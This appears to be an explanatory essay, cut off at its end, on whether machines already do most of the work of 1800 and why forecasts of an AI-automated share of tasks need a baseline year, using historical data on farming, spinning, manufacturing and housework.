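# Most Tasks of 1800 Are Already Automated: Why Automation Milestones Need a Baseline Year

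## The claim and the argument built on it

Automation is the shift of work from people to machines. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that by some year AI will be able to automate 20% of the tasks that people do, or most of them, and that economic growth will speed up sharply along the way. According to a common claim, machines already do most of the work that people did in 1800. Yet growth in the rich countries settled at around 2% a year per person and stayed there. A critic can therefore argue that the world has already automated most of its tasks once, and that ordinary growth followed.

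Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes a forecast of this type. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, roughly the part of work that the brain does, and AI that could automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years. He admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5% through a few one-off successes such as driverless cars, and at 50% it might already be having a transformative effect. He estimates that automating 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and about half of that pays for labour.

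*Transformative* means causing a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Explosive growth* means growth about ten times faster than today's, or about 30% a year for world output and about 20% for output per person. Mechanization, meaning automation by pre-AI machinery, was a large part of the industrial revolution, so it was transformative almost by definition. The critic's precedent can therefore be evidence only against the forecast of explosive growth.

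Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated this argument in *The Great Inflection* (2023). Besiroglu, a research scientist, gave a 65% chance that growth becomes explosive once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people now perform. He would call growth explosive only if it stayed at ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. Clancy, an economist, put the chance at 10% to 20%. He pointed out that ten years of growth at 20% amount to about ninety years at the usual 2%, long enough to get from covered wagons to rockets.

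Part of Clancy's case was the record of earlier machines. Gangs of dockworkers once unloaded ships by hand. Robots replaced people on assembly lines, and electronic computers replaced the people, also called computers, who had done sums with pen and paper. The workers moved to the remaining jobs, and American growth continued at roughly 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu did not dispute this. He thought it was a good question why past automation had not sped up growth, and looked for the answer in how AI differs from older machines.

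### Tasks, baskets and shares

A percentage of tasks means little without a definition of a task. A task is a unit of work, smaller than a job, that a person or a machine can perform, such as threshing grain or proofreading a page. Davidson wants the smallest units available, because it is hard to count a task when a machine can do only half of it.

A hypothetical bakery has two workers, each working eight hours a day. The assistant kneads dough for six hours and serves customers for two. The baker, who earns twice as much per hour, spends the whole day shaping loaves and minding the oven. This fixed list of tasks is the *task basket*. Each task has a *weight*, the importance we give it, and there is more than one sensible way to choose it. Weighted by hours, kneading counts for 6 out of 16, or 37.5%. Weighted by wages, it counts for 25%, since the assistant earns 6 of the bakery's 24 units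 of daily pay by kneading, where one unit is the assistant's hourly wage.

Now the owner buys a mixing machine, and the assistant stops kneading. The *automated share*, which is the total weight of the tasks that machines do, rises from zero to 37.5% if we weight tasks by hours and to 25% if we weight them by wages, and both figures are correct. The *baseline year* is the year the basket and its weights come from. A basket drawn up in 1900 stays fixed, so it will never include answering online orders, even if the shop later takes them.

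Davidson uses wages, and he takes them from 2020. His formula is the bakery sum carried out for a whole economy:

weight of task T = (all pay that people earn while doing T) ÷ (all pay that people earn)

The automated share is the sum of these weights over every task now done by machines. He writes that a researcher could, in principle, list the tasks each person does, record the time and pay for each, and ask whether AI could do it instead. He grants that this would involve many arbitrary judgment calls but thinks rough conclusions are still possible. Doing this for 1800 is harder because nobody can observe the work people did then.

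### Doing a task and being able to do it

The mixing machine also brings out an ambiguity in the word "automated". There may be a mixer in the manufacturer's catalogue and none in the shop. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple rule for when a firm makes the switch. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, define automation as moving a task from labour to capital (machines and equipment), and in their model a firm uses capital for a task whenever

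output per machine ÷ rent of the machine ≥ output per worker ÷ wage of the worker

If the mixer kneads as much as three assistants but costs as much as four, the bakery keeps its assistant, and a person still does the kneading even though a machine could.

Forecasts about AI mostly concern what machines could do. In Davidson's terms, AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could complete the necessary engineering and reorganisation of work within a year by making it a priority, and if doing so would pay for itself. AI could "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. Neither definition requires that anyone has used the AI for the task.

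In the report's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guesses that about three years will pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He expects actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to over 95%, assuming that developers manage to give the AI the goals they intend. He allows more time for use to spread because past technologies took decades to show up in growth figures, and because he expects resistance from the workers and organisations that AI would replace.

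The claim that machines now do most of the work of 1800 is about machines in use. These machines already cost less than workers, and farms and factories have been built around them. Setting "machines do 70% of the old tasks" beside "AI could do 70% of today's" therefore compares use with ability. To make the comparison fair, one would have to wait until AI is in use across that share of tasks, or date each old task's automation from when a practical machine for it first existed, which could be long before most people had one.

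### Davidson's two figures

The critic's objection appears in Davidson's own work. An appendix to the full version of his study, the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), lists objections to talking about a percentage of cognitive tasks. The first begins, "We have already automated >70% of 1700 tasks?" The imagined objector adds that growth didn't explode then and asks why this time should be different. Davidson doesn't calculate the 70% or give a source for it. He also doesn't say which country he has in mind, though the share must be lower wherever people still hoe and thresh by hand. He replies briefly that he expects AI automation to be faster and that it could become complete.

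The companion post makes a narrower claim with a higher figure, that humans "may have automated" more than 80% of the cognitive tasks they performed as of 1700. The only support it offers is a remark in brackets that most people worked in agriculture.

Davidson defines cognitive work very broadly, as everything the brain does in the course of a job. A plumber does cognitive work when he looks at a leak, picks a plan and decides second by second what to do next. By that standard, a thresher who judged whether the grain had come loose was also doing cognitive work, and the threshing machine replaced his judgment as well as his physical labor. Presumably this is why the figure is so high, and why farm work in 1700 can be described as mostly cognitive tasks that machines have since taken over. Someone who thinks of cognitive work as what clerks and lawyers do would arrive at a very different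 number.

Davidson also uses the 70% figure as part of an objection to expecting explosive growth, while the 80% figure supports the point that people have often found simple ways to automate a large part of their work without getting close to automating the rest. He suggests that AI might automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 in the same way, and that this might feel like "progress as normal" if it took many decades. A critic could use both points, because the second gives a reason why automation might reach most tasks but stall before reaching all of them.

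Neither figure is a reliable measurement. Davidson offers both as rough guesses, and they refer to 1700. The economy of 1800 had its own tasks and weights, so a claim about that year needs a separate estimate.

### The argument in four steps

With the date moved to 1800, the critic's argument runs as follows.

1. Machines now do most of the tasks of 1800. For this to hold, the tasks that machines have taken over must make up more than half of the basket, using the hours or wages of 1800 as weights.
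2. Growth did not explode while this happened. That needs a growth record which covers the whole period of mechanization and stays far below the explosive mark throughout.
3. Automating most of today's tasks would be the same kind of change. This needs AI to resemble the older machines in whatever kept growth steady before, including how fast they spread and how much work they left to people.
4. So automating most of today's tasks would not bring explosive growth. Here the critic needs the further assumption that a similar change has a similar effect, even though there is only one earlier case to learn from.

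Economists hold views close to the first three steps. Jones and Tonetti call AI the latest form of a centuries-old process. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and now one combine harvester does the work of dozens of farmers. Software and simple robots have taken over most of what typists, travel agents and elevator operators used to do. Jones and Tonetti also describe past growth as stable.

The first step assumes that the tasks of 1800 still exist, which is open to question. A farmer driving a satellite-guided tractor does not do what a man with a hoe did. If these are two different tasks, nobody performs the tasks of 1800 any more, with or without machines, and the automated share has no clear meaning. Jones and Tonetti usefully treat them as a single task, tilling the soil, for which people keep inventing new procedures. The critic needs a similar assumption. It's a reasonable one, though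 Jones and Tonetti make it partly to keep their model simple, and it suits ploughing better than work on goods that nobody had in 1800.

Jones and Tonetti's own conclusion is quite different from step 4, at least if one reads that step as a promise of business as usual. In their model's projections, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and reaches 5% a year or more in every scenario they try. But it speeds up very slowly, and after twenty years output per person is only 4% above the constant-growth path. Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers are preliminary and likely to change, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the fraction of tasks that machines had taken over. Still, one can see AI as a continuation of the old process and expect faster growth from it.

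Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Clancy, who argues from the historical record, says two developments would break with it. Machines could start taking over tasks much faster than before, or they could end up doing everything, leaving no human work to limit output. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely requires one or the other. They are closer on the economics than their probabilities suggest, and much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will take over tasks and how many it will leave to people.

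## Farming: how much of the work of 1800 machines now do

More people farmed in 1800 than did any other kind of work. Whether machines now do most of that year's tasks therefore depends heavily on what share of those tasks was farm work and how much of that farm work machines now do.

### America and England started far apart

Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimated that 74.4% of the American workforce worked in farming in 1800. Stanley Lebergott had earlier estimated 83.3%. The estimates differ partly because Lebergott's method counted almost all rural enslaved workers as farm workers, while Weiss used county records from 1820 and 1840 and concluded that nearly a fifth of them did other work. By 2000 farming's share had fallen to 2.4%, according to Olmstead's *Agriculture*, the introduction to the farming chapter of a collection of American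 historical statistics.

English workers had begun to leave farming much earlier. *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor 2024) estimates that 42% of men in England and Wales worked in agriculture in 1813–20. The estimate is unusually reliable because the law required baptism registers to record the father's occupation from 1813, and it draws on nearly all of the 11,400 Anglican registers. The share had barely changed from 43% in 1761, but it fell to 28% by 1851 and 11% by 1911, and is between 1% and 2% today. *When did Britain industrialise?* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen 2013) estimates that agriculture employed 37% of Britain's whole labour force as early as 1759.

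This difference matters because the critic needs machines to do more than half of the basket. Suppose we use shares of workers in place of shares of hours and leave out unpaid housework for now. On Weiss's figure, the American claim holds on farming alone if machines do a little more than two thirds of farm work, since 0.67 × 74.4% is about 50%. In England and Wales, automating all farm work would bring the total to only 42%, so the claim there also depends on spinning, weaving and other work.

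### A field of wheat

Wheat is a convenient crop to follow because each step in producing it had a simple hand method in 1800, and we know roughly when machines replaced that method.

In 1800, a farmer ploughed by walking behind oxen or horses and holding the plough in the furrow. Then he dragged a bundle of brush over the soil to break it up. John Deere began making ploughs with a steel cutting edge in 1837, and later in the century farmers could ride on gang ploughs, which cut several furrows at once. By 1930 a tractor pulled the plough. Farmers in 1800 also scattered seed by hand, but horse-drawn seeders and drills took over this work during the nineteenth century.

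At harvest, farmers had to find extra workers to cut the wheat with sickles and tie it into sheaves. The mechanical reaper that Cyrus McCormick invented in 1831 only cut the grain, so people still had to gather and tie it. By 1890 farmers had the binder, which both cut and tied the grain.

Threshing meant beating the grain loose with a flail, and it could keep a hired man busy through the winter. Workers then winnowed the grain by tossing it in the wind to blow off the chaff or by turning the handle of a fan. Threshing machines reached American farms in the 1830s and in time did the winnowing as well. The combine later merged the reaper and the thresher, so it threshes wheat as it cuts it and leaves no sheaves to tie. A machine had already taken over binding, and the combine made it unnecessary. It seems fair to count binding as automated, since people stopped doing it because of machines,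 even though nothing performs it on a modern wheat farm.

Olmstead gives the labour an acre of wheat required at three dates. He assumes a yield of twenty bushels an acre at each date, so the hours per 100 bushels are five times the hours per acre. The last column compares the midpoints of his ranges.

| Date | Main equipment | Hours per acre | Hours per 100 bushels | Hours removed since 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
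| 1820 | Walking plough, brush, hand sowing, sickle, flail | 50–60 | 250–300 | – |
| 1890 | Gang plough, seeder, binder, thresher, horses | 8–10 | 40–50 | about 84% |
| 1930 | Tractor, gang plough, combine, trucks | 3–4 | 15–20 | about 94% |

Horse-drawn machines had cut about 84% of the original hours of farm work before farmers had tractors. Tractors and combines cut only another ten percentage points.

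These numbers are rough. The US Department of Agriculture's long-running series on labour requirements, which Alston and Pardey discuss in *Agricultural Productivity*, seems to rest on experts' opinions about best or average practice, and it ended in 1986 because of doubts about its accuracy. The wheat figures above probably come from the same kind of judgment. Their date is also uncertain. *History of American Agriculture*, an online timeline, gives the same 250 to 300 hours for the same hand tools but assigns them to the 1830s. Neither date is 1800, though farmers with sickles and flails can hardly have been much faster then. Only a very large error would change the conclusion. If hand methods had taken only 25 hours an acre, less than half of the estimate, machines would still have removed about 86% of the work by 1930.

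### From the first machine to the last field

Most of these machines existed long before most farmers had them. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, know of few consistent counts of farm machinery from before the twentieth century, so nobody can date the spread of the reaper and the thresher closely. Both arrived in the 1830s, and Olmstead includes a binder and a thresher in his equipment for 1890, which suggests that they took about half a century to spread. Weiss (1991), in *Long Term Changes in U.S. Agricultural Output per Worker, 1800 to 1900*, found that output per farm worker grew noticeably faster after the Civil War than before, which fits a slow start followed by wide use.

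The record is better for later machines. The dates below come from Olmstead and from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Machine | First successful version | Partway | Nearly everywhere in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine | 1836 | Half of wheat acreage by the late 1930s | Almost 95% of wheat acreage by 1950 |
| Petrol tractor | 1892 | 920,000 in use in 1930 | Had largely replaced horses by 1960 |
| Milking machine | 1905 | Half of cows by 1950 | Nearly all commercial dairy cows by the mid-1960s |
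| Cotton picker | 1928 | About 4,000 in use in 1950 | Virtually the whole crop by 1970 |

The combine took more than a century to come into wide use. Early models suited only the huge ranches of the dry West, and some needed forty or more animals to pull them. In 1920 the country had only about 4,000. Manufacturers then made the machines smaller and more versatile, and within thirty years combines harvested nearly all the wheat. Early tractors were useful mainly for heavy jobs such as ploughing. A general-purpose model that could move between rows of growing crops appeared in 1924, and air-filled tyres followed in the 1930s. Milking machines spread slowly because many farms had no electricity and little money.

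A machine can be capable of a task long before machines do most of that work. In 1836 a machine could harvest and thresh wheat in one pass, but a hundred years later combines still harvested only about half of the American crop.

Wheat was also mechanised earlier than the rest of farming. Around 1940, people still milked perhaps 90% of American cows by hand, and dairying took more than one and a half times as much labour as cotton. People still picked cotton by hand too, and in 1945 the country had only 107 mechanical pickers.

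Figures for farming as a whole suggest that the parts that were slow to mechanise later caught up. Alston and Pardey report that output per hour of American farm labour rose nearly twentyfold between 1910 and 1990, while output per acre more than doubled. Dividing the first figure by the second removes the effect of higher yields. The land that an hour of work could cover therefore rose a little under tenfold, and hours per acre fell by nearly 90%, in addition to any savings before 1910. If we take 90% as the share of farm work that machines have taken over, farming contributes about 67 percentage points to the automated share of 1800's work in the United States and about 38 in England and Wales.

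Counting tasks instead of hours gives a lower number. In the estimates that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT, machines did fewer than half of American farm tasks in 1950, although combines were by then harvesting nearly all the wheat. For recent years, their estimate for agriculture falls between those for retail trade (about 50%) and computer manufacturing (more than 85%). The number is lower partly because they give every task the same weight, so a step that took weeks with a sickle counts the same as one that took an afternoon. Their model calls for equal weights, but for a claim about the work of 1800, it makes more sense to weight each task by the time people spent on it in 1800.

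### Has anyone automated ploughing?

A farmer with a tractor in 1930 could plough an acre in a fraction of the time it had taken with a horse, but someone still had to steer the tractor along every furrow. This leaves open whether the tractor automated ploughing or only made the ploughman faster.

Measured by hours saved, a step that used to take ten hours and now takes one is 90% automated, and ploughing is almost entirely automated. All the percentages above use this measure.

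Another, stricter test counts a step as automated only if no person still performs it. The tractor of 1930 fails this test. It replaced the oxen and horses that pulled the plough in 1800, but it left the ploughman's steering and judgment to a driver, who could now cut three furrows in one pass. Satellite guidance can take over much of the steering, but ploughing passes the test only on farms where nobody needs to drive the tractor or ride in the cab.

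The choice of test greatly affects the total. Threshing and winnowing pass the strict test, since they happen inside the combine, and binding has disappeared. Ploughing, sowing and reaping fail as long as somebody drives the machine. Olmstead gives hours for the whole acre, not for each step, so suppose, for illustration, that binding, threshing and winnowing made up half of the hand labour. Then wheat would be 50% automated by the strict test and 94% automated by hours saved. If all of American farming were like this, it would contribute about 37 percentage points to the automated share for 1800 under the strict test, and farming alone would no longer be enough to support the critic's first step. Once tractors and combines drove themselves everywhere, the strict figure for wheat would rise from 50% to nearly 100%, but this would save at most three or four of the original fifty-five hours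 an acre.

Jones and Tonetti allow a middle course, counting a partly automated task as a percentage. That seems sensible for measuring how much labour farms have saved. But the strict test is closer to what Davidson means when he says AI could "readily automate" a task, because his definition requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. A critic who compares the 94% figure for wheat work with Davidson's milestone is comparing farmers who became many times faster with workers who would no longer be needed.

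### Other reasons why farms need fewer people

Farm employment can fall without automation, so its decline is not a direct measure of how much work machines took over. Shaw-Taylor reports that the share of men in farming in England fell from 64% in 1601 to 43% in 1761, well before the mechanical reaper. Imported food can't explain this fall, since England and Wales became a net exporter of grain in the early eighteenth century. Farmers grew more food per worker without the machines described above.

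A share can also fall while the number of workers rises. England and Wales had 1.7 times as many people in farming in 1851 as in 1600, but other occupations had grown faster. In America, the farm population rose from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910, while its share of the national population fell from 44% to 35%.

Imports did matter later, as Britain came to buy much of its wheat abroad during the nineteenth century. An English harvest worker could lose his job to American grain without his task being automated, because the task had moved to another country, where a person or a machine might be doing it. Some of the fall in Britain's farm share to 11% by 1911 must have come from these imports.

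Horses pulled the American gang ploughs and binders of 1890, so the 84% saving came from machines and horses together. But people had to look after the horses and grow their feed. About 27% of the cropland Americans harvested in 1910 fed 24 million horses and mules, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Crops and Livestock*. Much of this work disappeared when tractors replaced horses.

Better seed and fertiliser save labour by raising yields, without a machine taking over any task. For maize, Alston and Pardey give 135 hours of work per 100 bushels in 1910–14 and 3 hours in 1982–86, a fall of 98%. Hours per acre fell by less, from 35.2 to 3.1, or 91%. The rest of the saving came from yields, which rose from about 26 bushels an acre to 103. Without that rise, 100 bushels would have taken about 12 hours in the 1980s instead of 3. Herbicides are a borderline case because they replace hoeing but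 aren't machines.

The wheat figures up to 1930 mostly avoid this problem because they assume a constant yield of twenty bushels. But new seed helped farmers settle the dry Great Plains. In 1929, farmers planted more than 80% of American wheat acreage with varieties that had not existed in the country before the 1870s.

Some of the work moved off the farm. Farmers early in the twentieth century produced most of their own food and fuel, while farmers now buy diesel, fertiliser and machinery that other people make. The wheat figures leave out those people's hours, so they overstate how much the human labour needed to produce a bushel has fallen. The size of the error is hard to estimate, but it makes the critic's first step look stronger than it is.

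All of these figures are for two countries that are now rich. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers still farm, about ten times the American share in 2000, and many of them hoe, reap and thresh by hand. Machines have therefore taken over the farm tasks of 1800 much more fully in rich countries than in the world as a whole.

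## Manufacturing and housework: what task records show

Measured by hours saved, farm work alone is enough to support the claim about 1800 for the United States, but not for England and Wales. Most of the remaining work was manufacturing, housework and serving other people, and manufacturing has the best records.

### Spinning and weaving

Spinning turns short fibres into yarn by stretching and twisting them. Edward Baines, who wrote a history of the cotton trade in 1835, described the hand method in a passage available as *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835* (2017). The spinner held a roll of combed cotton to the spindle, turned the wheel with one hand and drew out the cotton with the other. This made a thick, loose thread called a roving. She then stretched and twisted the roving one length at a time, stopping after each to wind up the yarn.

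Nearly all spinners were women and children. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. That probably made spinning the largest employment outside farming. An earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), puts the figure at up to 20% of women and children. Many spun for only part of the year. *Stranded Spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) reports that spinners worked hardest in winter and often left their wheels for the harvest. Spinning's share of all hours worked was therefore smaller than its share of workers.

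A hand-loom weaver made the yarn into cloth by passing a shuttle back and forth across stretched threads. It could take up to ten spinners to supply one weaver, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette.

*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much cotton yarn one worker could spin in a day with each new machine. It measures yarn in hanks of 840 yards. Sixteen hanks of the coarse yarn common in the mid-eighteenth century weighed a pound. The table converts the estimates into the hours of labour needed to spin sixteen hanks, assuming a twelve-hour day for every machine.

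| Date | Machine | Spindles | Labour for 16 hanks | Hours removed since the 1760s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | Hand wheel | 1 | 24 hours | – |
| 1770s | Spinning jenny | 16 | 7.5 hours | 69% |
| 1770s | Water-frame | 48 | 3.75 hours | 84% |
| 1790s | Hand-powered mule | 169 | 1.4 hours | 94% |
| Early 1830s | Power-assisted mule | 298 | 14 minutes | 99% |

A sixteen-spindle jenny of the 1770s made a spinner only about three times as productive as the hand wheel did. Machines were worse than fingers at drawing out the cotton, so threads broke and the spinner had to stop and mend them. Larger and faster versions of the same machines saved much of the remaining time.

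The water-frame and the mule also spun finer yarn than the wheel, so a pound of their yarn was longer and took more work than the table suggests. Maw and his co-authors make a cruder estimate by weight, which includes the work of preparing the cotton. On the same assumption about the working day, a pound took about 32 hours by hand and about one hour in 1850, a reduction of 97%. An older estimate by Harold Catling shows a much larger reduction, from 500 hours by hand to little more than one in 1825, but it refers to very fine yarn that nobody in Britain had spun by hand, so Catling had to use the pace of Indian spinners.

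By 1800, British factories had already taken over a large part of cotton spinning, with wool and flax to follow. A British basket for 1800 therefore contains less hand spinning than one for 1770, but probably more hand weaving. Allen (2016) argues in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that cheap factory yarn sharply raised the demand for hand weavers from the 1780s, before power looms drove them into poverty and unemployment.

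### The same article made by hand and by machine

For other trades, the best evidence comes from a survey Congress ordered in 1894, while some people who remembered the old methods were still alive. Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, published it in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*. His agents collected 672 pairs of production records, 626 of them for manufactured goods. Each pair described one precisely specified article, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes, made once by traditional methods and once in a modern factory.

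The agents listed every operation in order, with its tools, power source, workers, their pay and the time it took. They scaled the hand and factory records to the same quantity of goods, then marked which factory operation did the work of which hand operation. In a factory that made garden rakes, for example, cutting the iron for a dozen rakes took 2 minutes and 24 seconds with water-powered shears. Inspecting the rakes and overseeing the plant took 24 minutes, without tools.

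Wright thought a summary of all this would be extremely valuable but impossible to calculate. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) calculated it from a digitised version covering 610 of the manufactured articles. Making them by hand took 7,152 operations, and making them in factories took 12,473. Steam or water power helped with about 3% of the hand operations and 48% of the factory ones. Factory production took about 86% less labour time in total.

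These articles were not a random sample, and Wright wanted the most modern factories he could find, so the average saving in American industry was probably smaller. The hand records were also about thirty years older than the factory records on average, although one went back to 1813. But the survey came before electric motors spread through industry, and manufacturers have had more than a century since to save more labour.

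Atack and his co-authors count an operation as mechanized if steam or water power did any part of it, so the 48% is not an automated share in the strict sense, where nobody performs the task any more. A shoe-trimming machine had a fast-moving blade, but a worker, much like the farmer steering a tractor, still had to hold the shoe against it and could ruin the leather with one clumsy turn.

*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2022), by the same three economists, examines how much of the time saving came from powered machines. It includes only products whose hand version used no steam or water power, and compares 4,405 matched operations. Factories used power in 55% of them. A regression comparing powered and unpowered operations used to make the same product implies that the average unpowered operation took about 30% of the time it had taken by hand, and the average powered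 one about 11%.

Factories saved a great deal of time even where they used no engine, because their workers specialised in one or two operations and made goods in large batches. One estimate attributes about a third of the gain in productivity to power, which alone would have removed about 44% of the labour. That estimate may be too high, since owners had most reason to buy machines for the operations where they expected the largest savings. But it also leaves out machines that workers drove with a pedal or a crank, which a broader definition of automation would include.

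The 2022 paper also gives a rare comparison between what machines could do and what they did. A team member who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs describing the hand operations, such as "cutting" and "overseeing", without looking at the survey. About 81% of the operations this person could classify were of a kind that a machine somewhere in the world could at least partly do by 1900. The factories used power for about 53% of them. A forecaster in 1900 would have reported a much higher figure by counting what machines could do than by counting what they were used for, even in factories that Wright had chosen for being modern.

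### Operations that vanished or appeared

In the shoe example, a hand shoemaker needed 72 operations and the factory needed 173. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a *last*, the wooden form around which he built the shoe. This took 54 minutes a pair. The factory bought standard lasts from a specialist, who turned them on a lathe, and used each one for thousands of shoes, so its records don't include carving lasts. Some of that work had moved to another firm, some was done by a machine, and some was unnecessary because the factory didn't fit each customer.

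We could count a vanished operation as automated, as with binding wheat, or leave it out because no machine performs it. In the 2022 sample, 329 hand operations had no factory counterpart. If we leave them out, the share of hand operations that machines had taken over, on the loose definition, is 55%. The share rises to 58% if we count them all as automated, and falls to 51% if we keep them in the basket but count none as automated.

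The same factories had 3,275 new operations that no hand worker had performed, such as tending the steam engine, supervising and inspecting. A basket of tasks fixed in the baseline year leaves them out. But people had to do them for the machines to run, so the basket misses part of the human work that replaced the old work. When Atack and his co-authors include these operations, the mechanized share falls to 47.5%.

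The dispute matters less if we count hours rather than operations. In the 2019 figures, new operations make up a third of factory operations but only 16% of factory time. Since the factory needed about a seventh of the original hours, the new operations used roughly 2% of the time that hand production had taken. Leaving them out would raise the total time saving from about 86% to 88%. The hand operations that vanished had taken only 3% of hand time. Hours are therefore a better measure for the basket of 1800 than a count of operations, which depends heavily on how finely the agents divided the work.

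Counting jobs would be an even worse way to measure automation. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), a blog post, quotes a study of English bootmaking between 1851 and 1911. As the trade mechanized, 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, because people bought more boots and workers did different tasks to make them. The net loss was about 5% of the jobs that disappeared, although Wright's office had already put the labour saved in American boot and shoe making at 80% in 1886.

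### Water, washing and fires

A household in 1800 also had to fetch water, carry fuel, keep a fire going, wash clothes, sew, cook and look after children, mostly without pay. Someone who made six trips a day to a spring sixty yards from the door would have walked about 150 miles a year, half of that carrying water. A tap removes almost all of this work, and a boiler with a thermostat does the same for tending fires, so both chores count as automated even under the strict test.

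Washing clothes is easier to measure. *Engines of Liberation* (2005), by Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, describes a 1940s test in which a farm wife did the same load of laundry by hand and with electrical equipment. Washing took her four hours by hand and 41 minutes with the machine. Ironing fell from four and a half hours to an hour and three quarters. Total time fell by about 71%, though one woman and one load are a small basis for a general figure.

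Nobody surveyed how households used their time in 1800. The earliest American time-use studies come from the first decades of the twentieth century, when many homes still had no running water or electricity. These and later studies show much less change in housework hours than the laundry test would suggest. *Time Spent in Housework* (Vanek, 1974) found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) combined many surveys to cover the whole population. It estimated that women of working age did about 18 fewer hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, with two thirds of the fall coming after 1965. Men did about 13 hours more. Averaged over everyone, including children and old people, time spent on housework rose slightly.

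Household machines have cut the time needed to do the washing of 1800 to a small fraction of what it was, which is the relevant measure for a fixed basket of tasks. This saving is hard to see in the surveys because people came to own more clothes and wash them more often, just as farmers used better seed and machines to grow more grain. The surveys are still a useful warning that much housework remained after the machines arrived, including cooking, tidying up and minding children, which people still have to do.

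Including housework changes the basket a great deal, and the effect depends on how tasks are weighted. Davidson's formula weights them by pay, so unpaid work counts for nothing. A family's washing in 1800 would count if a hired woman did it but not if the mother did. Weighting by pay also gives almost no weight to the work of enslaved people, who were a large part of the American workforce. Weighting by hours avoids both problems. A researcher could instead assign unpaid work the wage of a hired servant or labourer, but would then have to guess both the hours and the wage.

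### A bounded estimate for 1800

We can roughly estimate the share of old working hours that machines have saved in the United States, using hours as weights. Weiss's figure puts about 74% of the labour force in farming. The table's split of the remaining 26% is a guess, with 16% in manufacturing, building and transport and 10% in services. We treat shares of workers as shares of hours.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
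|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work taken over by machines | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Manufacturing, building and transport taken over | 45% | 85% | 95% |
| Services taken over | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| **Result without housework** | **66%** | **81%** | **89%** |
| Housework as a share of all hours | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Housework taken over | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| **Result with housework** | **43%** | **69%** | **83%** |

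Only some of these inputs are based on measurements. The farm share comes from Weiss's reconstruction, and the 90% for farm work comes from the rough labour figures in the previous section. The 85% for manufacturing is close to the saving in Wright's survey, while the 45% is only the saving that steam and water power seem to have produced there. Applying either figure to building and transport is a guess. All the table's figures for services and housework are guesses too, although the laundry test and the time-use studies make a saving of nearly 100% or nearly zero implausible.

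The middle case supports the critic's first step, and it doesn't depend much on housework. If housework took 40% of all hours, the other work contributes 49 percentage points, so machines need to have removed only about 3% of housework for the total to pass half. The low case falls short because it combines several pessimistic guesses, so I think the claim is probable for the United States but not established. The middle results are close to the 70% and 80% that Davidson guessed for 1700, but this may be a coincidence, since small changes in the assumptions would move the results by several points.

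For England and Wales, we start from the 42% of men who worked in farming and guess 43% for manufacturing, building and transport and 15% for services. With the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate is 76% without housework and 66% with it (range 36% to 81%). This estimate depends more on the factory evidence, and it leaves out women's paid work, including the spinning that remained in 1800.

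The claim is much harder to defend under the strict test. If farming is 50% automated by that test, as in the earlier illustration, it contributes only about 22 points to the American total once we include housework. For the claim to hold, machines would also have to do half of everything else with nobody operating them. Piped water and automatic heating count towards that half, but a person still guides the cloth through most sewing machines, loads the washing and drives the lorry.

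Some tasks of 1800 have changed little by either test. People still nurse the sick, raise children, teach them to read, judge disputes, govern and preach. They now have better tools, and a printed or recorded sermon can reach far more people than a preacher's voice, but it has not replaced preachers. Trade has been partly automated. Machines now do most of a shopkeeper's arithmetic and record-keeping, while people still negotiate, advise customers and decide what to stock. In 1800 these activities were a small part of the basket of tasks because most people were busy producing food, cloth and heat.

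## Why an automated share needs a year

The middle estimate of 69% for the United States depends on a basket of tasks from 1800. The same machines would give a different figure on a basket from 1900 or 2020. A formula shows where the year comes in:

A(t, b) = Σ w(i, b) × m(i, t)

A is the automated share at time t, measured against baseline year b. The sum runs over every task i in the basket of year b. The weight of task i in that year is w(i, b), and the weights add up to 1. The term m(i, t) is 1 if machines do the task at time t and 0 if people do it. For a milestone about what machines could do, m becomes 1 once they can do the task.

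A partly automated task can have a value between 0 and 1, such as the 0.9 for farm work in the estimate for 1800.

The formula contains two years, but forecasts usually give only one. "AI will be able to automate 20% of tasks by 2035" sets t to 2035 but doesn't specify b. Most people will assume that the forecaster means the tasks of today, but "today" keeps changing. Over a long enough period, the choice of b can affect the automated share more than changes in what machines can do.

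### One history, three answers

An imaginary country had no machines in 1800. Everyone there earns the same hourly wage, so hours and pay give the same weights. Machines now do all the farming and make all the goods, and nobody has to operate them. Care and teaching still need people. People also earn money from work that nobody did in 1800, such as writing software and editing films.

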